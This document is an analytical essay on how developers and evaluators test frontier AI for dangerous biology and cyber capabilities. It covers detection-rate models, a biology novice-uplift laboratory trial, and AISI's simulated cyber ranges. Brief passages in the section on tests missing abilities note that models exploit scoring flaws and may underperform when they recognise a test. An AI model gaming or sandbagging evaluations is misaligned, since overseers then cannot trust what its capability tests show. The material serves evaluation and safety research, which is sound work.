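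Spacing tests by compute has a clear advantage over spacing them by date, because a developer knows how much compute it is about to use and can schedule a test in the middle of a large run. But ability can rise a long way while compute hardly changes. GPT-4 Turbo's large gain on the buffer-overflow test came from better tools, with no further training. Even a change in the software that runs the tests can change the result. On the same tasks, METR measured o3's time horizon at 94 minutes with its old system and 78 minutes with its new one.

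Training methods have also changed. A LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, links the recent speed-up to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. The post predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning accounts for a large share of compute spending. If that is right, a small increase in total spending has produced a disproportionately large gain. Effective compute should include such gains, but developers can measure how much a new method adds only by testing the resulting models' capabilities, so they can't use compute as a substitute for those tests.

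In its study of Anthropic, METR was confident that faster growth in compute had not caused the acceleration. It very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. A schedule based on compute alone would be sound only if compute drove the acceleration.

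Both companies later tied testing less closely to compute. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic kept the fourfold increase as one trigger for a full assessment and added a second, six months of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation gains. It also asked testers to forecast informally how much results might improve before the next round. In its April 2025 revision, OpenAI stopped basing testing on a multiple of compute and instead based it on the models and agents it planned to deploy, along with significant internal ones.

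### When tests miss an ability

Even a well-placed test may miss an ability that a model has. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*. They assume that evaluators can order all their tests along a single scale of danger, *y*. A function *r*(*y*) gives the tests' sensitivity at each level, which is the rate at which they detect that a system has reached it. They also assume that any test above the system's true level, *y*ₜ, detects nothing.

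The evaluators' estimate, *ŷ*, is the highest level at which any test detects the ability:

*ŷ* = sup(*y* : *M*(*y*) = 1)

where *M*(*y*) = 1 means that the tests found the system capable of level *y*, and "sup" means, roughly, the largest such value. The probability that the estimate comes out no higher than some level *z* is then

P(*ŷ* ≤ *z*) = exp(−∫ *r*(*u*) d*u*), with the integral running from *z* to *y*ₜ

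If the sensitivity is a constant *k*, this simplifies to e^(−*k*(*y*ₜ − *z*)). It is as if detections were scattered at random along the scale, with an average of *k* per unit. The estimate is the highest detection below the system's true level, so it falls short of that level by about 1/*k* on average.

In the paper's first example, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and systems advance by one unit per time step. Bova and colleagues compare two test sensitivities, one four times the other (values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results). With the more sensitive tests, evaluators notice the threshold crossing half a step late on average. With the less sensitive ones, they notice it 1.5 steps late on average, and there is a chance of just under 10% that they still haven't noticed when systems reach the top of the scale.

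The paper then reduces the sensitivity to 0.1 above level 6, to represent evaluators who have run out of resources for harder tests. The weaker tests now miss the crossing altogether 40% of the time, since one unit at 0.5 plus four units at 0.1 makes 0.9, and e^(−0.9) is 0.41. The better tests miss it only about 10% of the time, because they have a full unit of good coverage just past the threshold. When the paper moves the threshold up into the thinly tested region, both miss the crossing more than 80% of the time.

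This adds a term to the spacing condition. Suppose one unit of *y* is one doubling of the time horizon and the tests have a sensitivity of 2 per doubling. For a 95% chance of noticing that a model has passed the warning rung, evaluators must allow for it getting 1.5 doublings beyond that rung, since e^(−2 × 1.5) is 0.05. This multiplies the required spacing by another 2.8. With the 89-day doubling time, the rung must then sit a factor of 11.5 below the threshold, so the warning rung for a 40-hour threshold drops from 10 hours to 3.5.

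Bova and colleagues also ask how evaluators should divide a limited budget between the most severe tests and those near the level that current systems have reached. If evaluators spend it all near the frontier, their estimates fall further and further behind, because they forecast the next level from earlier estimates that were already too low and so aim the new tests too low as well. If they spend it all at the danger threshold, they can't see systems approaching the threshold, and the long absence of warnings may persuade people that it is far away and that they can safely spend less. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend a balance between the two in every period, though they don't derive a ratio. They also conclude that starting late is expensive, because evaluators have to build more tests in less time and know less about where to aim them.

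The advice is sensible, but several of its assumptions are weaker than they look in the formula. Some of Apollo's precursor tasks turned out harder than the activities they were supposed to precede, and in such cases the tasks have no single order of difficulty to put on the scale. Models also sometimes pass tasks above their true level by looking up solutions or exploiting flaws in the scoring, and METR has to check its runs for the latter.

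The paper assumes that new tests at a given level succeed or fail independently of the old ones. Real tests overlap much more, because different models tend to fail the same tasks and two suites built in the same way may have the same blind spot. Doubling the number of tests will therefore less than double the sensitivity. Sensitivity may also fall over time if models learn to underperform when they recognise a test, as Bova and colleagues point out.

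They also acknowledge that *r*(*y*) is hard to work out for real evaluations. They could not convert the results of published tests by Apollo and METR into sensitivities, so the 2 per doubling in the example above is a guess.

A more basic limitation for a developer that wants to rule out a danger is that the estimator gives only a lower bound. Bova and colleagues leave for future work the matching estimate of what a system can't do. A low *ŷ* could come from a weak model or from insensitive tests, and the developer can't tell which without a measured *r*(*y*).

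## The biology ladder, from knowledge questions to laboratory work

Most of METR's measured growth rates come from software tasks, which a model can complete by itself. Making a biological weapon is laboratory work, so a model can contribute only by advising whoever does it or by designing something on a computer. Evaluators therefore build biology ladders mainly by making the format more realistic, not by making the tasks longer. The bottom rung is quiz questions about biology. On the top rung, people with almost no training attempt the laboratory work, some with a model's help and some without. Developers often use several formats at once. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic ran long virology tasks, questions that include images, computational biology tasks, an uplift trial, and sessions in which experts probed the model for dangerous help.

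### Knowledge tests

The simplest format is multiple choice. LAB-Bench is a set of such questions about biology research, each with one correct answer. METR (2026) puts the cost of creating it at $2.9 million, but developers can run it cheaply on every new model.

A score depends on the answer format as well as on knowledge. On questions with four options and one right answer, a guesser scores 25% on average. Other biology tests are multi-select, so the test-taker must choose all the correct statements and no others. Five statements allow 31 possible selections, so a guesser scores about 3%. A score of 50% is therefore much harder to get on such a test than on LAB-Bench.

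By 2025 the leading models were beating the expert baseline on tests of biological knowledge, according to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Passing these tests shows only that a model can recognise correct facts, many of which anyone could look up, so it is the weakest evidence of danger on the ladder. METR points out that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so these scores no longer help to rule out a risk.

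### Troubleshooting questions

Biologists learn a lot from experiments that go wrong, and much of this is tacit knowledge, know-how that people rarely write down. The nonprofit SecureBio developed the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to measure some of this knowledge with questions about diagnosing and fixing failed experiments. Passing it adds evidence that a model can give useful advice when a textbook method doesn't work. METR estimates that the test cost about $400,000 to create.

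About three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions of the test they took, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* (May 2026). The article puts the latest models at 55% to 61%, on a par with teams of top virologists. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of the experts on questions from their own specialties.

Developers can no longer use the VCT to rule out danger, even though it isn't strictly saturated. The best of these models still failed about 40% of it, but a pass mark set at the expert baseline is only 22%, and models were well beyond that by early 2025. The remaining questions could support a new rule-out argument only if someone showed that a dangerous user would need the answers, which is hard to argue when most experts don't know them either.

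VCT scores can also be hard to compare because evaluators use different parts of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts 279 questions in the full set, while the Hindustan Times counts 322. The Beam results leave out 172 questions that require images, so they aren't directly comparable with full-test scores. Because the questions exclude explicitly hazardous material, the report treats the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to misuse biology from start to finish. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test is more directly relevant to misuse because its questions cover pathogens that biosecurity experts selected for their potential use in weapons. Its human baseline is also partial, since each expert answered only a subset of the questions.

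OpenAI has its own set of questions on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. In 2024, it reported that GPT-4o scored 69% when ten attempts were combined into one consensus answer. Less than a third of the marks were therefore left to gain, two years before the current models.

### Long written plans

A model could answer questions about every step of a project and still fail to put the steps together. Evaluators test for this by having the test-taker write a plan for the whole project, which specialists mark against a rubric that covers the key steps.

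This format takes more work per result because people have to write and grade the plans. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The group without Claude provides the human baseline, though only a rough one because the group was so small. The institute listed no such trial at the other six developers it compared.

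Models working alone now score near the maximum on some long tasks. *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, gives scores of 0.79 to 1.00 on long-form virology tasks across the models Anthropic compared. The UK's AISI reported in December 2025 that major models could reliably write protocols for making viruses and bacteria from genetic fragments. But evaluators can't carry out a dangerous plan to see whether it works, so a high score means that the graders found few errors, and they may have missed one that would make the plan fail.

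### Design tasks on a computer

A written plan can rely entirely on published methods. In a design task, an agent uses specialist software or writes its own code to produce something new, such as a program that predicts what a biological sequence does. Passing adds evidence that the model can do part of the work itself. This ability matters more for experts who want to create something new than for novices who copy a known method, so design tasks partly test for a different threshold. Anthropic now concentrates on whether its models could replace or greatly speed up expert researchers, according to MCNAIR, which reviewed the company's risk assessment for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newest automated test for this that MCNAIR knew of was from May 2026.

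The human baseline is expensive because it requires people who know both biology and machine learning. On one task that requires both, predicting function from sequence, Mythos Preview's average beat the 75th percentile of a group representing the top of the American labour market in that field, but didn't consistently match the 90th.

Other tests leave models more room to improve. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on choosing and running specialist biology software. Many scored around 80% when the question named a function and they had to find a suitable tool. All seven did worse when the question described a realistic project. The agents could run the software, but most couldn't do so consistently. They often failed because they mishandled data or made mistakes when working unattended, and extra biological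 detail in the instructions didn't reliably help.

Agents also have trouble deciding what to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is separate from LAB-Bench, contains 20 tasks built from real laboratory records. Each agent sees the records up to a decision point and must choose the next step, which the benchmark grades on 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. One-sentence hints showed that the agents often had the necessary knowledge but hadn't applied it. The scores come from a single run per task, and a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one, so the agents' true ability could be somewhat higher.

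Developers are still adding tests at this level. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduced 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI argues that benchmarks built from images in scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday lab results.

### Uplift trials on paper

A written uplift trial measures how much of a model's ability an ordinary user can get from it, whereas the model's own score shows what it can do when specialists write the questions. In its trial of GPT-4o, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet alone, the standard model, or a research version that didn't refuse dangerous requests. Their tasks covered all the main stages of creating a biological threat.

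*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), by Zhang and colleagues, used eight existing sets of tasks. Ten people without a scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, attempted coding and agent tasks, usually one each. The main finding was that model access made novices 4.16 times as accurate. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical blog post, points out that their accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so they still got most questions wrong. It adds that the results were noisiest on the one task it considers a real test of dangerous ability.

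The VCT results are more informative because they allow a comparison with experts. Novices with models scored 28%, slightly above the experts' 22%, but the latest models scored at least 55% on their own. The novices may have used different models, so the exact gap is uncertain. The gap still suggests that novices miss out on much of a model's ability when they have to decide what to ask and which answers to trust.

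Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on a longer task in a virology trial. Average scores ranged from 0.27 in the control group to 0.68 for an agentic version of the model. People using Mythos Preview produced plans with an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Despite this improvement, a typical plan would probably still not work.

### The laboratory trial

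Only a trial in a physical laboratory shows whether people can turn a model's advice into a result. Earlier public studies of this kind were short or had at most ten participants. From June to August 2025, Hong and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit Active Site, ran a much larger one with 153 people who had minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers to block dangerous requests.

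All participants received four hours of training in using AI models before they were randomly assigned to groups. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks, which used low-risk materials and together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set the goals but gave no instructions, so participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. Scientists who didn't know which group a sample came from judged the results.

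The main outcome, which the researchers registered before the trial, was completion of all three core tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production). Four people with models managed it, compared with five without. The percentages for individual tasks come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet only | Internet and models |
| --- | --- | --- |
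| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences is statistically significant, although cell culture comes close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference in cell culture was significant, with 80% of those with models succeeding against 63% of those without. The group with models also succeeded at that task about six days earlier. When Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, more people with models than without reached each step except the completion of molecular cloning.

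So few people finished the core sequence that the main comparison had little power to detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 people and 31. With five completions in the control group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would have raised the rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. Two more completions among the people with models would have put that group ahead.

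The three core tasks also gave less independent evidence than they seem to. If success on each had been unrelated to success on the others, only 1% or 2% of participants would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, partly because people had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, and probably also because a few able participants did well at everything. The result therefore depends heavily on which group those few people were in.

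After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to combine all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes a modest loss and more than a doubling, but it makes a very large effect unlikely. Because they chose this analysis after seeing the results, it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance.

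Most experts had expected more novices to finish. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 forecasters and specialists before the results were known. The median predictions were that 12% of novices would finish without models and 27% with them, and the virologists' medians were 30% and 40%. The trial clearly contradicts the prediction that over a quarter of novices with models would finish. It is weaker evidence about relative uplift, because the ratio of the two median predictions, 2.25, is within the trial's interval for the core sequence (0.24 to 2.62).

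### Missing skill or bad advice

Participants could use o3 from the first day, and o3 had already outscored almost all the virologists on the VCT, the troubleshooting rung. Yet access to it had no clear effect on their laboratory work. So the gap between the written tests and the laboratory isn't simply the result of comparing new models with old ones.

One reading is that written tests overstate the danger because they leave out hands-on laboratory work, which is the hardest part. That work requires sterile technique, steady handling and the ability to see whether cells are healthy, which people learn more easily by watching and practising than from text. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also lack the background to ask good questions or notice wrong answers, whereas specialists write the questions in benchmarks. People who used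 the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. On this reading, even a perfect score on the VCT would be weak evidence of what a novice could make.

The other reading is that the trial understated how much models can help a novice. Forty percent of the participants with models never uploaded an image, although images could have helped with troubleshooting, and four hours is not much training. The models' advice was also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the trial's transcripts and laboratory notebooks to examine how participants chose materials and a method for the cloning task, a step they could do entirely on a computer.

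Hong and colleagues had counted 56 of the 60 participants who requested materials as choosing correctly. But many had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had both the right materials and a suitable method for their last attempt. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, compared with 16% of the whole group. If all 60 had made the right choices and succeeded at the same rate, about 32% of the group would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the people without models. That estimate is probably too high, because the participants who chose correctly were likely more able than the rest.

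Bad advice seems to explain the pattern across tasks better than a lack of hand skills alone. More than half the control group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and the models' help was clearest there. The models gave no measurable help with cloning, where part of the difficulty was in work done on a computer. Hands-on failure still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people who had made the right choices failed anyway.

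Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. This makes a larger effect plausible today, but better answers to old questions don't show that a novice could act on them. No laboratory trial with 2026 models had appeared by early November 2026. Parry and colleagues told forecasters the result of the first trial and asked them about a repeat in 2026. The median prediction was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks. The forecasters did not have the evidence from the reanalysis.

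Under either reading, a developer could not use the 2025 result to rule out danger from a 2026 model. If wrong advice held the participants back, newer models may no longer give it. If a lack of practical skill held them back, the result may still apply, but the trial was too small to show that. Hong and colleagues caution against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case, because tools built around the models could make them more useful. They also left out acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, which could make the real task harder than the trial.

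### Why laboratory results arrive late

A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, including designing and piloting the tasks, obtaining ethical approval and recruiting participants. The paper appeared in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session. Developers typically have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. At the 89-day doubling time that METR measured for software tasks, time horizons would grow about sixfold in eight months. Help with laboratory work may improve more slowly, but nobody has measured the rate.

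Money is less of an obstacle than time. The trial cost $1.9 million, more than the VCT but less than LAB-Bench. One of METR's researchers helped run the trial, and METR says most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. A benchmark is cheaper to repeat, but its developers soon have to pay for a new one if models beat the experts within months. METR considers skilled staff the main bottleneck, especially people who can run the operation.

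METR proposes a laboratory trial about every six months, with benchmarks to check each model in between. If results took as long as they did in 2025, the latest trial would always cover models from roughly 8 to 14 months earlier. METR accepts some delay where a developer can still tighten safeguards after release, provided the risk in the meantime is low. This doesn't work for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't take it back. METR also suggests a continuous trial, which would recruit new participants as new models come out.

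All of this concerns novices carrying out known procedures. Trials with expert teams working on new designs would be harder to run, because experts are harder to recruit and evaluators would have no established procedure to judge the results against.

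## The cyber ladder, from short puzzles to simulated networks

Hacking is easier to test than laboratory work because a model can do all of it on a computer. Evaluators build a target, let the model attack it without human help, and use software to check whether it succeeded. Cyber tests can therefore get closer to the dangerous activity than biology tests can, and they produce results in hours or days instead of months. As in biology, the ladder starts with quiz questions. It ends with the cyber range, a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a long, multi-step operation.

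### Questions and competition puzzles

Two of the largest knowledge tests, SecEval and CyberMetric, contain more than 2,000 and about 10,000 multiple-choice questions respectively. In *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)*, Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) found that leading models had levelled off at about 70% on tests of this kind, but succeeded only 20% to 40% of the time in contests where they had to attack an opponent's systems while protecting their own. A good score on the questions is therefore a poor guide to whether a model can carry out an attack. The paper calls the 70% saturation, although that score leaves plenty of room for improvement unless many of the questions are faulty.

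AISI skipped this rung and went straight to capture-the-flag challenges, according to Ghanem's talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). These challenges are easy to score, since a program only has to check whether the model found the hidden text. Public challenges such as Cybench's also come with human results from competitions, but players publish their solutions, and a model may have seen them in training.

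Public challenges are now too easy for the best systems. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* (Constantin, July 2026) reports an interview with David Slater, co-founder of the security-testing company Armadin, who said that his AI agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks and that by late 2025 his team considered those benchmarks useless. Slater has a commercial interest in this claim, but OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose about as fast, from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*.

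Models took longer to solve AISI's own challenges. None could complete an expert-level one before April 2025. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that a year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Digital Today, citing AISI's next report, gives success rates on the hardest tasks of 71.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's two scores differ by more than the two models' scores do, so these results can't show which model is better.

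### Challenges built in tiers

Evaluators who write their own challenges can choose what each one tests and keep the solutions off the internet. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 50 that Google DeepMind built this way with outside organisations. The researchers started from more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's threat analysts had catalogued, and selected seven typical patterns of attack. Within each pattern they looked for bottlenecks, the stages that take human attackers the most time, effort or expertise. A model that makes one of those stages much easier could change how many attacks happen, so the company concentrated its tests there.

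This gives the necessity premise better support than borrowed puzzles do, because each challenge represents a stage of attacks that really happen. (An attacker might still find a way around a particular stage.) In early 2025, the company reported results for an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash:

| Tier | Challenges | Solved | Share solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strawman | 2 | 2 | 100% |
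| Easy | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| Medium | 28 | 4 | 14% |
| Hard | 12 | 0 | 0% |

The share falls at every tier, as it should on a well-ordered ladder. Google DeepMind made 1,270 runs, an average of about 25 per challenge, and 209 succeeded. Gemini solved 12 challenges at least once and never solved the other 38. If Google DeepMind spread the runs evenly, Gemini succeeded in about two thirds of its runs on those 12. GPT-5's results on METR's tasks had a similar split between tasks it could do and tasks it couldn't.

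Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues concluded that the model could neither carry out a complete attack nor help significantly with a high-impact one. The 38 unsolved challenges, 36 of them in the top two tiers, left a comfortable margin for ruling out both capabilities. More than half the set is in the medium tier, where evaluators could expect to see the next improvements. But a later model could solve 76% of the set without solving any hard challenges, so a total score is much less useful than the results by tier.

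Tiers don't always work this neatly. Irregular, which rates its challenges with the SOLVE rubric, has a suite called FrontierCyber that sets models security objectives on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares two OpenAI models on its four tiers:

| Tier | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
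| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol performed about equally well on the first three tiers, and GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard tier than on the medium one. Sol's 14% on easy challenges did not predict worse performance on hard ones. Only the elite tier was clearly harder than the rest for both models, and only failure on that tier could still support a rule-out argument.

### Multi-step scenarios

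A model may write a good attack program and still fail to complete an operation, because it picks the wrong next step or can't recover from its own mistake. Tests of single tasks don't reveal these failures. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* reports that recent models had mostly saturated the company's existing task sets, even the hard ones, but none had solved any of its new scenarios.

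Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* sets out how such scenarios work. The company studies a real incident, works out what decisions the attacker faced, and draws these up as an attack tree, a diagram of which steps depend on which others. It then builds a new environment around the tree, so that a model can't rely on remembering the incident. The benchmark has three nested levels:

- **Task:** one skill in isolation, with no need to plan.
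- **Path:** a sequence of steps along one branch of the tree.
- **Campaign:** a full operation with several possible routes, in which the model has to adapt when something goes wrong.

Comparing a model's results across the levels can show where it fails. If it passes the individual tasks but fails the path that links them, it has the separate skills and can't yet combine them.

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 27% of CyScenarioBench attempts on average, and GPT-6 Astra in 59%. By then GPT-6 Astra had solved 20 of the 22 challenges in Irregular's separate suite of single tasks at least once. The lower rung was nearly exhausted while the higher one still had considerable headroom, which is the order in which a ladder should fill up. (Solving a challenge once is a lower bar than an average success rate, so the real difference between the rungs is probably smaller than it looks.)

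Irregular acknowledges that its benchmark measures only coarsely how errors build up over a long operation. The benchmark also doesn't fully cover several models working together, although an attacker could run as many copies as they could afford.

### Why AISI built its own ranges

AISI had both commissioned new capture-the-flag challenges and adapted public ones. Ghanem gives several reasons for moving most of this effort to ranges.

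One is that the challenges were too simple. Most ran only on Linux, whereas company networks include many Windows machines. The target was usually a handful of small programs that could all reach one another, so a model could quickly map all of it. Real networks have internal barriers and false leads, and intruders spend a lot of time exploring them. Ghanem points out that nobody designs a competition around this exploration because it is boring, but it may be one of the bottlenecks where a model's ability to keep doing tedious work matters most.

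The scoring was also too crude, because it recorded only whether a model found the hidden text. Evaluators couldn't tell how far a failed attempt had got unless they added checkpoints or read the logs. Finding the text also isn't harmful in itself. In a range, evaluators can check whether the model achieved a real effect, such as getting data out of the network or changing how a simulated industrial machine behaves.

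AISI looked at existing ranges before building its own. Most were for training people, and often allowed only a narrow set of actions, to demonstrate one particular weakness. Others came from programs that assemble a network from standard parts. Ghanem explains that such a network lacks a coherent story, in which a document in one place reveals something useful about another. The people who could build better ranges are mostly busy defending real networks. AISI therefore ran its ranges as collections of full virtual computers on its own servers, which gave it control over every machine and connection.

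### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. The model starts with access to the network and must steal data from a protected internal database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes how evaluators group the steps into nine milestones, so a failed attempt still shows how far the model got.

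Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never reached the end. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of its 10 attempts, making it the first model to complete the range. By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10.

The newer checkpoint also completed AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes the range as a seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview completed some attempts at the 32-step range but none at Cooling Tower, so the number of steps can't be used to compare difficulty across ranges. That version got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of Cooling Tower, so its failure didn't show whether it could attack industrial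 equipment.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that later steps in The Last Ones need longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge. A model that averages 16 steps has therefore done less than half the work. The average also doesn't show how much attempts vary. Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI planned to let anyone download, averaged 17 steps, one more than Opus 4.6, yet it did complete the range in at least one attempt. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July 2026 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

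The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps in the comparison with Kimi K3, and the two most capable had completed the range in six and seven of ten attempts. Models could still become more reliable at finishing, but several had now done it at least once. For those models, evaluators could no longer use The Last Ones to rule out the ability to attack a small, weakly defended network.

### AISI's estimates of the cyber trend

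AISI also calculates time horizons from its shorter, self-contained challenges, using METR's approach but focusing on an 80% success rate. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for instance, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the institute's estimate of the cyber horizon's doubling time fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, with the later figure measured from late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said it couldn't tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

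The revision affects how far apart the rungs should be. In the earlier example, with a 40-hour threshold and 180 days for testing and preparation, the warning rung would be at about 24 hours if the doubling time is 8 months, and at about 17 hours if it is 4.7 months. A developer that had set its rung in November would have had to lower it three months later.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any one model, since leaving out each in turn gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that a separate study by Lyptus Research, which worked with ten security professionals, found doubling times of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. The two organisations' results agree reasonably well, given that they used different tasks and periods.

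AISI couldn't measure the new models properly. Its longest challenge takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five every time and, once AISI removed its limit on computing, the sixth as well. Without that limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The limit keeps models comparable, but the published horizons therefore understate what an attacker using more computing could get from the same models.

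### Zero Energy

After The Last Ones, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest was Zero Energy, a simulated company that does sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its defences.

AISI had arranged the weaknesses in earlier ranges into a route for the model to find. Zero Energy had no such route, so models had to look for a way in that the designers didn't know about. The network also had stronger access controls and software that watches for attacks. AISI spent five months on the range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

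On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had solved its hardened cyber range, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) and Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
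| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol had come close to finishing The Last Ones, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, so Zero Energy did separate it from the newer models. But the success rate jumped from 0% to 100% between one model and the next, so AISI could not use the range to watch scores rise slowly towards a completed attack. Time and cost still distinguish the two Astra models, but they measure efficiency and don't establish an upper limit on ability.

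AISI also saw the models form hypotheses about the defences, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen on its earlier ranges. For a threshold that concerns original research into attacks, this behaviour matters more than the score, because following a known route wouldn't show that a model can do such research.

The result has one serious flaw. A mistake in the network's configuration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing ones. They still had no login details, but they skipped part of the operation AISI had designed. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI describes the findings as a floor on the models' capabilities, partly because it hadn't seen such behaviour before. Better tools, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the results.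 The findings are a floor for the part of the attack the models carried out, but they don't show that the models could have completed the part they skipped.

### What a completed range leaves out

In The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, models started inside the network, faced no defenders, and were not penalized for setting off alarms. Completing either range shows that a model can attack a small, poorly protected network once someone has given it access, which is how AISI interpreted Mythos Preview's result.

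Zero Energy came closer to a real company, but nobody was watching the alerts and responding to them. AISI had switched off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in a simulation, and the machines lacked the latest security updates. The goal was only to gain administrative control of one part of the network. In all these tests, AISI wanted to measure what the models could do without the safeguards that would normally obstruct an attacker, so the results can't show how hard it would be to misuse the public versions.

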